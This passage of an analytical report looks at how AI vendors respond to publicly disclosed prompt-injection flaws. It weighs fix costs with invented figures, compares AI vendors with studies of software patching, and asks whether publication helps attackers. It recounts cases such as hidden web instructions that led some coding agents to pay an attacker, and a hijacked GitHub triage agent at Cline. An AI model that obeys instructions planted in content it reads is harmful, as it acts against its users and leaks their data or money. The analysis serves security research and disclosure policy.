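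Two apparent patterns rest on one example each. Recall is the only case where a demonstration came before the launch, and Fable 5 is the only one where a vendor withdrew a major model. Recall was also easy to test and came from a company already in trouble with regulators, so nobody can tell from this case alone how much the timing mattered.

### Weighing a fix against its cost

Much of this is what one would expect from a company comparing costs. Suppose a vendor makes a change when

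*s*(*H* + *P* + *K* + *R*) > *F* + *U*.

The left side is the loss that the change would prevent, which is a share *s* of the vendor's total expected cost. In that total, *H* is what the vendor expects to pay over the next year because of harm from attacks, *P* is the expected cost of bad publicity, *K* of customers leaving, and *R* of regulation and lawsuits. On the right, *F* is the cost of building the fix, and *U* is the value of the usefulness lost.

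Suppose a mail assistant has a flaw that lets it forward a user's tax documents to a stranger. The figures here are invented. While the flaw is private, the vendor expects to lose $300,000 if it leaves the flaw unfixed: $200,000 from harm, $20,000 from publicity, $60,000 from lost customers and $20,000 from regulation. Once a researcher publishes the flaw, more attackers know the method and customers start asking questions, so the expected loss rises to $2 million: $500,000 from harm, $400,000 from publicity, $800,000 from lost customers and $300,000 from regulation.

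| Response (invented figures) | Cost of fix + usefulness given up | Share of loss removed | Loss prevented while private | Loss prevented after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap patch | $50,000 + $0 | 50% | $150,000: worth it | $1 million: worth it |
| Restricted feature | $100,000 + $500,000 | 90% | $270,000: not worth it | $1.8 million: worth it |
| Withdrawn product | $100,000 + $10 million | 100% | $300,000: not worth it | $2 million: not worth it |

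The cheap patch saves more than it costs with or without publication, but publication makes it more urgent. Publication also makes restricting the feature, which wasn't worth the cost before, the vendor's best option, with a net gain of $1.2 million against $950,000 for the patch. Withdrawal still costs about five times what it saves. If a government threatens penalties that the vendor expects to cost $15 million and can avoid only by withdrawing the product, withdrawal prevents $17 million in losses at a cost of $10.1 million.

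Different figures would give different results, but the real cases fit the general pattern. Salesforce treated human approval as the customer's decision until the press covered PipeLeak. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only under threat of penalties. A delay before launch is less disruptive than a withdrawal because no customer depends on the product yet, which helps explain why Microsoft could postpone Recall.

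The comparison is less useful for explaining why vendors delay easy patches. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have fixed its image leak within weeks. But a vendor acts on its own estimate of the loss, which can be badly wrong. OpenAI told Rehberger that loading images was a feature, and Slack decided that PromptArmor's evidence was insufficient. Publication can both correct the estimate and increase the loss, because it alerts customers, as well as executives who never read the original report, to the flaw.

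A vendor's calculation leaves out losses that fall entirely on others. If a hijacked assistant leaks a customer's database and the customer bears the whole loss, *H* is zero, however large the damage. The vendor's decision can then make business sense and still leave others worse off. An outsider who publishes a demonstration of the attack shifts some of the loss to the vendor.

### Disclosure and patching in ordinary software

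Economists studied how publishing vulnerabilities affects software vendors long before attacks on chatbots began. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked vulnerabilities, to examine how disclosure affects the time a vendor takes to release a patch. It also examined how patching times varied with the vendor and the flaw.

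An earlier version, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), reports that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

The researchers did not assign disclosures at random, so flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay private. They may be easier to find or affect better-known products, for instance, and vendors might have hurried to fix them anyway. Statistical analysis can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as severity, but not for every difference that matters. The study also measured how quickly patches arrived, but users need patches that work as well as patches that arrive quickly.

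The basic finding probably carries over to AI vendors, who also worry about embarrassment and lost customers, but the 29-day figure does not. In the older studies, a vendor had either released a patch or not, but a vendor with a flaw in the model itself can release a filter overnight and leave most of the problem in place. Publicity could therefore make the first response faster without making it better, as with Microsoft's narrow fix for Zenity's first Copilot Studio attack.

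Fixes to hosted AI services reach every customer at once, whereas users of ordinary software often install patches late, if at all. But researchers would struggle to repeat the older studies on these services because many of the fixes have no public date.

Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, a smaller result that may be more useful for AI than the headline figure. Arora and colleagues suggest that this might reflect CERT/CC's better communication with vendors and the value of its analysis. AI vendors have had trouble in both areas, as when Microsoft was slow to fix EchoLeak and Slack was confused by PromptArmor's report. A coordinator who understood both the product and the attack might have saved weeks without any publicity.

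### What researchers gain from a finding

A researcher may earn $100 from a vendor for reporting a serious flaw and far more than that indirectly, through reputation, a better job or new customers. A dramatic attack on a famous product earns the most. The ten cases in the table involve only five companies, counting Slack as part of Salesforce, although hundreds of companies sell AI products. The weakest products may well be ones that nobody has publicly attacked.

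Conferences affect when researchers publish their findings. Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences, take place around the beginning of August, and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents, Supply Chain Attacks, and Critical Flaws Define the Week* (2026) lists research on prompt injection and rogue agents among that week's main news. Zenity published AgentFlayer in August 2025 and its attacks on Claude and Atlas in August 2026. A fixed date can give a vendor a useful deadline, but it can also tempt a researcher to hold a finding until the conference. Zenity waited seven months to publish its Atlas attacks, though this may simply have given OpenAI time to work on a fix.

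Many of the researchers in these cases work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. In August 2026, Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* described a hidden instruction in an email and reported that the company's own email product had caught it. Proofpoint, another email security firm, ended an article about the same kind of threat with an invitation to schedule a product demonstration. A test designed by the seller is weak evidence that the defense works, and the seller has little reason to test free alternatives, such as removing one of the agent's tools.

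Commercial motives can also lead security companies to exaggerate a threat without saying anything false. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said attackers had "actively weaponized" indirect prompt injection. Its leading example was a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Further down, the report said the team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

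Unit 42 also rated attacks by what the attacker wanted, because it had little evidence of which attacks worked. Under that method, an attempt to destroy data counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Google found similar commands on websites in its own survey, published in April 2026, and considered them unlikely to succeed. A reader who saw only Unit 42's rating would be much more worried.

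A commercial motive doesn't make a finding false. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak, and anyone with a copy of Recall could check Beaumont's claims. The motive matters most when outsiders can't check the claim, such as an estimate of how many agents are exposed, or when a researcher shows one success without saying how many attempts it took. Security firms are more believable when they publish something that hurts sales, as Darktrace did in May when it acknowledged in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far.

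### Whether publication arms attackers

The main objection to publishing before a fix is that criminals can read the same posts as users. Researchers have long taken this concern seriously for ordinary software. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to measure how disclosure affects attackers as well as vendors. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a later analysis of the release of exploit code. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months, while defenders were ahead in the other six, so the timing of a release could help either side.

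For AI agents, the best evidence comes from searches of the public web for hidden instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Many were very different from the attacks in security research. About 4,000 tried to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 tried to expose AI bots, and 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. Site operators had written four-fifths of the injections in the main web sample.

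Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. The models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and that was when smaller models received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google searched a similar archive and also found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and messages meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, usually crudely. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. This is the most direct evidence against the objection. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected them to become more common and more sophisticated.

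Both searches matched known phrases, so they could miss a well-disguised attack such as Aim's EchoLeak email. Neither covered private email, where the most serious demonstrations began, and Google's archive omitted most social media.

Reports from later in 2026 describe more deliberate attempts to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. One used a fake documentation page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license, payable to the attacker in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The other campaign impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models mistook the fake site for the real one, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

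In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals were advertising tools for generating malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar tool resembles the attack on Gemini that Nassi and colleagues had presented a year earlier. The sellers may have borrowed the idea, though criminals were already sending fake invitations to people. Proofpoint called the tools experimental and suspected that most criminals had little incentive to change methods while tricking people still worked so well. As of November, Proofpoint had not established that these attacks were widely used (Underhill 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

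In October the security firm Barracuda analyzed a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. The email carried a harmful attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could make the assistant describe the message as urgent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

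One of the best-documented attacks began with a researcher's work. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, set up a Claude agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. The researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, found that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack the agent (*Clinejection*). He reported this privately on January 1, 2026, and followed up several times without an answer.

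Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what happened next. On January 28 somebody attacked the project with a method copied from a test Khan had left in a public repository, and stole credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes, according to its *Postmortem* (2026), but deleted the wrong access token while replacing its credentials. On February 17 someone used the still-active token to release an altered version of Cline. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got another AI agent, OpenClaw.

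OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably hunting for bug bounties. A criminal with the same access could have distributed malware instead. The episode supports part of the objection, because the attacker apparently learned the method from Khan. But the attack came 12 days before his blog post, so delaying the post would not have prevented it, though using a private test repository might have. Cline also had the report for 27 days before the attack and concedes that it did not address the flaw until Khan went public.

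So far, published AI research has led to little visible crime, and in Cline's case the vendor's silence did more damage than the blog post. That could change as agents gain more access and criminal tools improve. The risk also depends on what a researcher publishes. It has been widely known since 2022 that text can hijack a model, so repeating this doesn't help attackers. An unfixed way to get data out of a particular product is much more useful to them. In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Adversa published a way to steal users' data through Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The vendor had known since June, yet Grok was still leaking data when the news came out, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). When a flaw is still unfixed, a researcher can tell users which feature to avoid and withhold the working details, which gives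 users most of the benefit and attackers less help.

### Reports that nobody hears about

Public cases are a biased sample of how vendors respond when outsiders report flaws. Researchers may have little to write about when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly, but being ignored gives them a grievance and a good story. In a hypothetical case, vendors receive 100 reports, fix 80 promptly and ignore 20. If researchers publicize eight of the fixed flaws and 15 of the ignored ones, someone judging from those 23 cases would conclude that vendors ignore 65% of reports, when they actually ignore 20%.

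Other omissions make vendors look better than they are. Some researchers sign confidentiality agreements, and others say nothing because they fear losing an account. If vendors did not act on their reports, outsiders will never count those cases. Successful thefts can also go unnoticed, so the small number of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Researchers also rarely publish failed attacks, so if ten teams fail to break a product and an eleventh succeeds, the public usually hears only about the success.

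Launches that a vendor stopped because of a private report are probably the hardest to detect. If a tester finds a serious flaw in an unannounced feature, the vendor can postpone it without telling anyone, and the tester's contract may forbid mentioning it. Recall's delay was visible because Microsoft had already announced a launch date. The table is therefore not good evidence that demonstrations rarely delay launches. Vendors could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many reports they receive, how many they accept, how long fixes take and how often a report delays a release.
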